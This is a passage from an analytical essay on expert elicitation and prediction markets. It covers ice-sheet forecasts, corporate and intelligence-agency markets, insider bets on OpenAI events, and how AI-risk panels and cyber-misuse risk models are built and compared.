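| Performance weights, as published | 84 cm |
| Performance weights, curve fitted exactly through the three quantiles | 117 cm |
| Performance weights, lowest value set at −3 mm a year | 70 cm |
| Every expert counted equally, each quantile combined separately | 53 cm |

The middle two rows differ by 47 centimetres, although the experts' answers and weights are the same in both. The published figure and the equally weighted one differ by only 31 centimetres, and that difference can't be attributed to the weights alone, because de Vries and van de Wal also changed the method of averaging.

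Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that de Vries and van de Wal had mistakenly written that the weights came from the experts' ratings of themselves, when they came from the test questions. They also criticized the alternative method, which in their view amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles. This produces narrow ranges because it gives little probability to any region that one of the experts considers unlikely. In tests on 33 panels, averaged quantiles failed a standard statistical test of accuracy on 18, at the 5% level.

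In a further response, De Vries and Van de Wal again argued that the study had never asked the experts the question it set out to answer. They seem right, because the experts estimated rates in a single year for separate ice sheets, and the analysts supplied the path to 2100, the shape of the curves and the correlations between the ice sheets. But the reply was right that averaging quantiles has a poor record, so giving every expert equal weight does not make 53 centimetres a safer figure. A panel that estimates the steps of an AI risk model has the same problem. Its organiser should also ask the experts directly about the final harm and investigate any large difference between the two answers.

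Other scientists object to expert elicitation altogether. Aspinall cites a 2005 survey on rapid climate change in which many refused to take part because they preferred to rely on future climate models. Refusals matter more when the pool of experts is small. Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 people, and 12 didn't answer.

### The larger exercise and the IPCC

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, the ice-sheet study mentioned earlier, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with more experts and a much better test. The study had 20 scored experts and 16 test questions. The experts judged snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea separately for each ice sheet. Each estimate assumed fixed warming of 2°C or 5°C, which kept out disagreements about future emissions.

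With 5°C of warming, the median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, and the 95th percentile was 178 centimetres. Including warming oceans and smaller glaciers put the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above two metres, and Bamber and colleagues advised planners to take that possibility into account. For 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres. Allowing for connections between the processes, so that a large contribution from one made a large contribution from another more likely, raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

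Bamber and colleagues warned that the "likely" ranges in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, could mislead anyone who relied on them alone. "Likely" in these reports means a probability of at least 66%, so there can be up to a one-in-three chance that the outcome falls outside the range. In 2021, the IPCC left their elicitation out of its main projections but used it, with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, for a separate set labelled "low confidence". Based on that set, the IPCC said that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

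This is a sensible way to report a number that nobody can check. A regulator could do the same with forecasts of AI catastrophe, basing routine decisions on the steps with good data and using the upper tail of the panel's estimates to decide which disasters to prepare for.

### What weights can and can't correct

Aspinall gives a simpler example of how weights can change an upper tail. After the first Gulf War, six experts estimated the number of deaths behind a health claim for reparations to Kuwait. Their best estimates were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874.

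| | Estimated deaths | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82 | 18 to 400 |
| Performance weights | 35 | 16 to 54 |

Weighting the experts by performance cut the top of the range of estimated deaths by a factor of seven. That would be a great improvement if the best-scoring experts were right, but this was never checked because nobody counted the deaths. The United Nations commission that judged the claim refused to admit the estimate because it was "not actual data".

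In another of Aspinall's cases, health officials worried around 2010 that XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome, might spread through donated blood. A panel of experts who had been scored on 15 test questions estimated that 1 in 279 Americans was infected, and the experts' range ran from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500. Researchers later established that XMRV was a laboratory contaminant and that the supposed infections weren't real. The test questions measured how well the experts judged uncertainty in their field, but they couldn't correct the false premise that people were infected. A panel on AI risk could make a similar mistake if all its members relied on a benchmark that turned out to measure memorised answers.

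### Carp that have not arrived

Bighead and silver carp have spread through much of the Mississippi basin, and US officials fear that they will become established in Lake Erie. Marion Wittmann, Roger Cooke and co-authors asked eleven experts what would happen if they did. The experts expected that the carp's total weight could match that of several of the lake's commercially or recreationally caught fish species combined, but that the carp would have little effect on those species.

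The experts also answered 15 test questions. In a 2014 companion paper, Cooke, Wittmann and co-authors reported that weighting the experts by their performance on these questions gave a better calibrated and more informative result than weighting them equally. The advantage was smaller, but still present, on questions that weren't used to set the weights. They also found that one or two test questions could be enough to predict how the two methods would compare on the rest.

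Weighting experts by their answers to a single question may improve on equal weighting when a panel has several very overconfident members, despite the earlier advice to use at least fifteen questions. With one question, an expert's calibration score is 0.66 if the truth falls inside their 90% range and 0.11 if it falls outside. Experts whose ranges are far too narrow will often miss, so many of them will receive less weight.

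One or two test questions are still too few to identify the best expert or to show that the combined forecast is well calibrated. The finding also comes from one panel, tested on the same kind of questions as those used to set the weights. Officials wanted forecasts of what a lake would be like with an established carp population, and the experts can't be scored on those unless the invasion happens. If experts have time for only two test questions, the organiser should probably use the answers to detect gross overconfidence and otherwise keep the weights equal.

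*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) notes that the value of the fisheries and the risk of lawsuits justified the cost of performance weighting in the Great Lakes studies. The stakes of frontier AI easily justify that cost too, so the harder problem is finding good questions.

### Adding weights to the IDEA protocol

Hemming and colleagues tested whether performance weights would improve forecasts already revised through the IDEA protocol's discussion and second estimate. They used 58 people's second-round answers to 13 questions from the reef study mentioned earlier, with about seven people per group. One question, for example, was how much bleached coral the next survey of a certain reef would find. Monitoring data later provided the outcomes for all 13 questions.

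| Typical group's result | Calibration score | Information score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles averaged, as IDEA usually does | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 |
| Distributions combined with equal weights | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Performance weights with the best cut-off | 0.36 | 1.56 to 1.68 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The biggest gain came from combining whole distributions instead of averaging quantiles, a change that needs no test questions. Performance weights then narrowed the ranges but did not improve their calibration. They also made some groups' best guesses less accurate than those of the middle-ranked individual, so Hemming and colleagues concluded that weighting was not guaranteed to help. The modest gain from weighting is probably overstated, because they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

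A small technical detail, the treatment of zeros, had a large effect on calibration scores. The true answer to two questions was zero, but the software requires three different numbers from each expert, so the researchers had replaced zeros in the experts' answers with tiny positive values. The true value then fell below every expert's range, even for those who had correctly guessed zero. When the researchers changed the true value to 0.000011, the typical calibration score rose from 0.36 or less to more than 0.53 for every method except quantile averaging. The answer to questions about AI is often zero, for example when no model completes a task or no attack of a certain kind occurs. Organisers should avoid such questions in a weighted test, or ask for a probability instead.

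Hemming and colleagues also struggled to find questions that would resolve within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. Such questions are easier to find for AI capabilities, because new test results appear all the time, but harder to find for AI harms, which are monitored much less well than the reef.

### Which AI questions resemble a volcano?

Frontier AI risk resembles the volcano in some ways and the ice sheets in others, so an organiser should sort the questions by when their answers will be known.

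| Question | When the answer arrives | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next model score on a named benchmark? | Within weeks or months | Volcano |
| How many novices will finish a laboratory task with a model's help? | Within months, if somebody runs the trial | Reef |
| How much damage will AI-assisted cyberattacks do next year? | After about a year, with disputes about AI's part in it | Volcano, but with poor instruments |
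| What harm would a model do if its safeguards failed? | Only if they fail | Carp |
| Will AI contribute to a mass-casualty attack within ten years? | After up to ten years | Ice sheets |

For questions like those in the first three rows, a standing committee makes more sense than a one-off panel. It could meet every few months, score its previous forecasts and then forecast about twenty new outcomes. Members would get dozens of results a year, and the organiser could check whether the weights were improving the forecasts, which can't be determined from the published Montserrat scores. Aspinall and Wadge treat each assessment as valid only until the next significant event at the volcano. Similarly, an AI committee should make new forecasts after a major model release, without waiting for its next scheduled meeting.

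Confidentiality can keep forecasters from learning whether they were right. The volcano committee didn't have this problem, because everyone on Montserrat could see whether the volcano had erupted. But a company may know how its unreleased model performed and never tell the people who forecast it. A company that asks outsiders for forecasts should agree beforehand to show them the results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

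An AI catastrophe may be harder to forecast than the loss of ice sheets. Satellites measure how much ice is lost every year, so glaciologists can check whether the early part of a forecast is on course. An AI catastrophe may have no such gradual build-up. An organiser can look for other early checks by asking each expert which events in the next year would most change their ten-year forecast, and then asking the whole panel how likely those events are. If an expert says that a successful trial with novices would double the risk, the trial's result will test part of that expert's reasoning well before the ten years are up.

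## Markets among people who hold secrets

The scientists on Montserrat all saw the same measurements. In a large company, by contrast, one employee may know that a big customer is about to leave and another that a product is running late, and neither may want to tell the boss. Some companies and intelligence agencies have tried to collect such knowledge by letting their staff bet on what will happen. More recently, some employees of AI companies appear to have been betting without permission.

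### Hewlett-Packard's sales forecasts

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes twelve markets at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, most of them on a product's monthly sales three months ahead. Between 7 and 26 people traded in each. The organisers chose staff from marketing and finance who knew different things, such as pricing plans or the intentions of large clients. They also recruited about five people from the company's research laboratories, who knew little about the products, so that the others would have someone to trade with. For each market, the organisers divided the possible outcomes into eight to ten ranges and issued contracts for each range that paid $1 if the result fell within it. People traded for a week, at lunchtime and outside office hours.

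Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the twelve outcomes, and the market came closer on six of them. If the two methods were equally good, the market would do at least that well by chance about one time in seven. The average error was 20% for the market and 22% for the official forecasts. The market did better at showing whether the official forecast was too high or too low, and its prices leaned in the correct direction all eight times. But both methods could be badly wrong. For one product, the official forecast was 1,838 units and the market's was 1,794, but the company sold 1,152.

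The official forecasts were an imperfect benchmark. Managers also used them to set quotas and pay, so they may not have been anyone's honest best guess. Chen and Plott heard that the official forecasters sometimes drew on the market's prices, which would make their forecasts more like the market's.

The three smallest markets, with 7 or 12 traders, are the closest to a frontier AI panel. Their errors were 49%, 53% and 10%, but there were no official forecasts to compare them with. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* describes a later test at Intel, where a form of racetrack betting beat the official sales forecast 59% of the time, which also suggests a modest advantage.

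### Google, Ford and a third company

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied much larger markets at Google and Ford, and a small one at a basic-materials company they call only Firm X in the published version (2015).

| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | 58 chosen employees |
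| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news | Weekly sales, new car features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Reduction in squared error compared with an expert | 27% | 26% | 8 to 9% |

The figures in the bottom row come from questions about quantities, such as sales or numbers of users. Only Ford had a formal expert forecast. Its market's squared error was 26% lower than the forecast's, which makes the typical error about 14% lower, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). At the other two companies, the benchmark was a set of ranges or a midpoint that a knowledgeable person supplied when the organisers wrote the question, perhaps with less care than a formal forecast would get.

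Google's employees were too optimistic, above all about their own work. Contracts that paid out if a project finished on time cost roughly 24 cents too much per dollar of payout. Prices of contracts on good outcomes also rose by three or four cents on days when Google's shares gained 2%. An earlier paper on the same markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that new employees were especially optimistic and that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so their trades were not independent.

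People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They tended to bet on success and made no reliable profit. Programmers and staff at headquarters, who were well informed but mostly had no stake in the project, bet against them and earned more. Over two and a half years, the optimism faded as experienced traders exploited it and unsuccessful ones dropped out.

This correction needs many informed people who don't work on the project, and a question about an unreleased AI model may have almost none. Firm X's prices were well calibrated from the start with only 57 traders, but those traders were forecasting things like unemployment and commodity prices, on which they had few secrets and no influence. They also had a lot of practice, placing about 220 trades each, so their results may not carry over to a small group forecasting an unreleased model.

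(Cowgill helped create Google's market as an employee and later received financial support from the company, though the paper reports its faults in detail.)

### Why Google's markets declined

Google's first prediction market, Prophit, ran from 2005 to 2011. Its founders meant it to become a public product, but most online gambling was illegal in the United States, according to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Google lobbied the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, to allow a public version. After the 2008 financial crisis, officials had little interest in loosening the rules, and the engineers moved on to other work. Cowgill later regretted that the team had treated the internal market as a step toward a public one instead of a product in its own right.

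Schwarz started a second market, Gleangen, in 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed a bet, but he struggled to find managers who would use the results. The teams that planned purchases for Google's data centres mostly accepted that a market would be more accurate, but they cared more about having forecasts they could explain, adjust and feed into other systems. At Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, a vice-president told Schwarz that his forecasts of safety measures would help divisions share information, but that the vice-president's own division was trying to restrict such sharing.

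In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest on language models. Employees forecast when Google would add such models to its products and how large its next model would be. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's managers much more than the staff who worked on language models. Schwarz realised that executives would have preferred forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft. He now thinks companies should start with questions about competitors, because forecasts of a rival's progress embarrass nobody at the company. An organiser of an AI panel could likewise ask company A's staff about company B's next model. They would have the expertise and would not be breaking a confidence, though they might exaggerate a rival's dangers.

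Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it had forecast trouble with a project. Google also ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because the prices might have become inside information. Most of the evidence on corporate markets therefore comes from questions that managers were comfortable asking. An AI company would probably be at least as reluctant to let its staff bet on whether a new model is dangerous. By 2024 Anthropic had an internal market, which an employee described as having a "focus on decision-makers".

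### The classified market

US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network in 2010. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there. Participants traded for points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest.

At about the same time, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid for a forecasting competition among people without access to secrets. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, asked thousands of volunteers for probabilities and combined their answers with a formula that gave more weight to volunteers with good records. In 2015 Goldstein and co-authors reported that these combined forecasts were about 35% more accurate than the classified market on the same 139 questions.

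Most of the volunteers were not superforecasters, and the two groups' answers were combined in different ways. The result therefore doesn't prove that superforecasters beat analysts who have secret information, though people often cite it as proof. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), reports that outsiders who traded in a market of their own did only about as well as traders in the classified market. Part of the volunteers' 35% advantage therefore came from the formula used to combine their answers, and an equally good formula might have helped the analysts too.

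A tie between the two markets would still mean that access to secrets gave the analysts no visible advantage. This may not hold for secrets in general, because the questions covered world events, on which there is plenty of public evidence, and an analyst who specialises in one region might have had no secret information about most of them. A confidential test result can come much closer to settling a question about an AI model.

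Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the classified market with the agencies' written reports in 2018. The reports express uncertainty in phrases such as "we cannot rule out", so they asked five experienced analysts to read 41 reports and state the probabilities they implied for 99 questions. On average, the market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points and those taken from the reports by 42. But only four of the fifteen events that the market put at 60 to 80% happened.

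The psychologist David Mandel objected that the study had largely measured the five readers' own judgment. The readers had made their own forecasts just before reading each report, and these correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then attributed to the reports. Their own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's, without any trading or averaging. Mandel added that traders could choose which questions to answer and when, while analysts who write reports usually have to answer what policymakers ask. He proposed a fairer trial in which analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions directly.

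Mandel's objection seems to refute the claim that the market forecast better than the reports' authors. But the study also found that the reports were hard to interpret. On 22 of the 83 questions with two or more readers, their interpretations differed by at least 50 points. Numerical forecasts would at least have removed that confusion.

The agencies made little use of the market. Funding ended in 2020, and one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had cited the market. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about how to make such projects last. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics and 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, while only 8% mentioned difficulty of use.

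### Bets on OpenAI

Employees who want to bet on their company can now use public markets instead of an internal one. These include Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency and operates its main platform outside the United States.

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, had told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the Wired report at length.

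Wired's report also included an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform. Polymarket's trades appear on a public ledger under digital wallet addresses, without the owners' names. Unusual Whales searched the ledger for suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets. Many concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

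That pattern is hard to explain as lucky guesses by thirteen strangers, but it doesn't show who owned the wallets or what the owners knew. One person can open many wallets, and people outside a company can bet on a rumour or copy an earlier trade. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, someone used another wallet to bet that he would return, and won more than $16,000. By then the press was reporting talks about his return.

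Filters like this can also flag many innocent people. Suppose insiders hold 50 of 10,000 positions, and a filter flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 40 insider positions and about 100 others, so most of the flagged positions will belong to innocent people. Nobody has published the real error rates for the 77 positions, and Wired's report doesn't connect any of them to the dismissed employee.

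### Platform rules and regulators

The platforms and regulators responded within weeks. Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for trading on inside information (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). In late March, Kalshi announced technology to block politicians, athletes and others from certain political and sports markets. The same month, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and against betting by people who can influence the outcome.

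*Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) describes other suspicious trades, including one trader's $1.2 million gain from predicting Google's list of the year's top searches before its release. That spring, the CFTC's director of enforcement called it a "myth" that insider trading law doesn't apply to prediction markets, and promised prosecutions. The Justice Department was reportedly investigating bets on the capture of Venezuela's president. An AI company employee who trades on a test result therefore risks prosecution as well as dismissal.

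### Does insider trading improve forecasts?

Both platforms have courted insiders on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The argument has some force, because an insider's trade pushes the price towards the truth and gives everyone who follows it a better forecast. An effective ban on insider trading would keep that knowledge out of the price.

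An insider who trades on secret information is selling something that belongs to an employer who trusted them with it. Employers can respond to leaks by letting fewer people see sensitive results, which shrinks the pool of informed forecasters. Waymo restricted access to its data more tightly after a 2017 lawsuit in which it accused a former engineer of stealing its technology.

Insiders can also drive other traders away. Suppose an event is 50% likely, one trader in ten knows whether it will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. Insiders buy only if the event will happen, so 55% of the contracts that people buy will pay out. Anyone who sells at 50 cents therefore loses five cents a contract on average. To break even, a dealer has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. If three traders in ten are insiders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents, and someone with useful but modest public evidence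 can no longer profit from it. The price may then depend on whether an insider trades. It is unclear how far this has happened on Kalshi or Polymarket.

An observer also can't tell why a price moved. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that a trader may be acting on inside information or on what people are saying on social media. A regulator who saw a price jump from 20% to 60% would still have to find the reason, and the person who knows it would have good reason to hide.

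The subjects of the bets are an even bigger limitation. The trades Wired described were about product launches and Altman's job. Anyone can see whether a product has launched, but a contract on a confidential test of a dangerous capability might never be settled. Public platforms also offer what their customers enjoy betting on. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

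Even a market on a dangerous capability might give a regulator very little warning. An insider earns most by buying quietly while the price is still wrong, and has no reason to trade months ahead if the plans might change. The thirteen new wallets appeared less than two days before the browser's launch. That left their owners time to make money, but a regulator would need longer to test a model and decide whether to delay its release.

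## Expert panels on AI risk

Public markets seldom offer contracts on AI catastrophes, so people who want a probability for one usually ask a panel of experts. Two large panels have given very different estimates, mostly because their organisers defined "catastrophe" differently. One panel gave each of eighteen AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the other put the chance of any AI-related catastrophe by then at 0.3%.

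### The 272-expert Delphi study

The higher figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran from September to November 2025. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The team found them through a database of experts, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. It tracked response rates only for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. That suggests around 40% of the panel came through professional networks or nominated themselves.

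MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions panellists from the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company, which means few panellists can have seen unreleased test results.

Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. In the second and third rounds, they saw anonymous comments, AI-written summaries of those comments and charts of the group's answers, and could revise their ratings.

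| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6%) | 7% |

These are averages across panellists. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar people, so they don't measure whether such people are right.

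Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. The paper gives no figures for how much the ratings changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the feedback changed anyone's mind. The team pre-filled each panellist's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. The team has published the data, so other researchers could measure the changes and check whether the 58 panellists who dropped out were less worried than those who stayed.

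### LEAP's much lower figure

The lower figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, set up to track expert opinion over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer separately. The 277 experts who answered one early survey were 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 industry professionals (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Like the Delphi panel, LEAP's expert panel is a broad group of people who know about AI, most of whom have no access to a company's secrets.

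In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people) within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

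| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The speed of progress multiplies the risk by about twelve in the first column and by five in the later ones. An employee who knew from unreleased results that progress would be rapid should therefore answer 1% for 2030 instead of 0.3%, even without special knowledge of how a catastrophe might happen.

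### Where the gap comes from

The Delphi panel's highest figure, 21.5%, is about 72 times LEAP's 0.3%. The severity threshold explains most of that ratio. We can see this from LEAP's own experts, because the institute also asked them about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens by then, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%. (Medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly, so this is a rough figure.)

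The lower threshold therefore raises the same people's forecast about fiftyfold and brings the two panels' forecasts within a factor of two of each other. This somewhat overstates the effect, because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than the Delphi study's million. But both questions share the $100 billion threshold, and LEAP's forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which could cause enormous financial damage without killing many people.

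The studies also count harm differently. LEAP's question concerns a single event, while the Delphi study asked how much harm each risk would do over five years, which lets panellists add up many small losses. One panellist doubted that safeguards could keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year, which would total $100 billion over five years. Cybercrime losses could also add up to that much. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report losses of $25 billion to the FBI in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. Estimating the years in between gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI played a part in 60% of those losses, ordinary fraud would pass the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

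The Delphi question also leaves out benefits. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called it "severely flawed" for this reason. If 200 graphic designers lose a year's work, the damage exceeds $1 million, even if everyone else gains.

The eighteen risks are far from independent, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competition between developers does harm by making other risks worse. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The team never asked for an estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance can't be lower than the highest estimate for a single risk, 21.5%, but it could be far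 higher, so after allowing for the threshold, the panels' estimates may still differ by more than a factor of two.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from how the organisers collected and combined the answers. The Delphi team reports means and LEAP reports medians. As in the earthquake studies, a few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. The choice matters most when panellists disagree sharply, as the Delphi team found its panellists did about the probability of catastrophe.

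The answer format may have raised the Delphi figures too. People who divide 100 points among labelled boxes tend to put something in every box, and an even split over five boxes would give catastrophe 20%. This could explain why even exposure to toxic content was given more than a 5% chance of catastrophe with safeguards, although one panellist wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely. The main Delphi scenario assumes that nobody adds new safeguards, whereas LEAP's experts could allow for them. In the Delphi scenario with added safeguards, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

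Small differences in wording can also matter. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its first report, in which it had mistaken a question about what other panellists would say for one about what would happen.

The choice of panel is the hardest cause to measure. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who already disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century. The concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%, and their views changed little after long discussion. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, this shows how large the effect of selection can be. The Delphi panel's members nominated themselves and rated their own specialities, so they were probably more worried than a random sample of experts. But generalists aren't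 always less worried than specialists. On LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, superforecasters gave 70% and experts gave 62%.

An organiser could separate these causes by randomly splitting one panel in two and giving each half a different threshold or answer format. Until someone does, a regulator should treat 21.5% and 0.3% mainly as answers to different questions. The Delphi figure is relevant to deciding whether to insure against very large losses, while LEAP's is relevant to concerns about the survival of civilisation.

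### Taking a cyberattack apart

Both panels asked for the probability of a final outcome, which gives a regulator little idea of what to fix. SaferAI asks experts about the steps that lead to the outcome instead. Murray and colleagues begin by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which yields 560 possible scenarios in cybersecurity alone. They discard implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded military network, and choose a few that represent the rest. For each, they estimate four things:

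Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose that without AI, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. Now suppose an AI model attracts 30% more groups, lets each make 50% more attempts, raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, and raises the damage from each success by 20%. None of these changes is dramatic, but together they multiply the expected harm by about 3.7, to about $187 million a year.

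The chance of success depends on a series of steps, such as getting into a network and then installing malicious software. Murray and colleagues first estimate every number without AI, from incident reports and historical rates, and have a specialist review the result. To test whether reviewers were checking the numbers, they sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which suggests he was checking, though it doesn't show that he would have noticed smaller errors.

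The next task is to estimate what AI changes. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this for a single step, writing malware, which it assumed would succeed 25% of the time without AI. It used Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles from hacking competitions, which measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Experts saw five puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each one, they estimated the chance that attackers would succeed with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

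The answers give five points on a curve from capability to risk. When a company releases a new model, an analyst can find the hardest puzzle the model solves and use the curve to estimate the risk without reconvening the panel. If the experts said 30% for one puzzle and 40% for the next, a model halfway between them would get 35%. The method's main advantage when experts are few and busy is that their answers can be reused for new models. Once models solve the whole benchmark, the answers no longer cover the most capable ones.

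A benchmark is also an imperfect guide to what attackers need. Competition puzzles have a known solution and no defenders, so two experts can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about how much it would help a criminal. Their estimates depend heavily on how they infer the model's wider abilities from the puzzle.

### Nine experts and a simulation

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the method to whole attacks. A convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten factors at five capability levels, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, and the protocol can require four numbers for each estimate, or up to 200 numbers per expert per round.

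Murray and colleagues tried to reduce the burden on experts by letting them work in their own time over several weeks and not asking them to estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. The experts also practised on calibration exercises, and superforecasters questioned their reasoning during the discussion. One risk model can still take a month of part-time work, which is a lot to ask of people whom AI companies and governments also want to hire.

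A computer then combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, running the model thousands of times with different plausible inputs. In each run, it picks one expert at random and draws every number from that expert's stated ranges. It multiplies the chances of steps that must all succeed, and accounts for alternative routes where attackers have more than one. Together, the runs give a distribution of yearly harm.

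Drawing all the numbers from one expert at a time keeps each expert's set of estimates intact. Suppose an attack has four steps. One expert gives each step a 90% chance, so the attack succeeds 66% of the time. Another gives each step 50%, so it succeeds 6% of the time. These results average 36%. An analyst who averaged the experts at each step first would get 70% per step and only 24% for the whole attack. This estimate is too low because it ignores that a person who is pessimistic about one step is usually pessimistic about the others.

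With only nine experts, one person can determine the panel's bad-case estimate. Each expert supplies about 11% of the runs. If one is far more pessimistic than the rest, that person's answers fill the top 11% of the distribution, and the panel's 95th percentile lies close to the middle of that expert's range. A regulator who sets a limit at the 95th percentile should ask to see the result with each expert left out in turn.

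The simulation has other limitations, most of which Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Its ranges reflect uncertainty about average values but not variation between attacks, so it probably underestimates rare, very costly attacks. It doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. It also starts from past attacks, which suits a twelve-month forecast better than a ten-year one.

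### Human-caused epidemics

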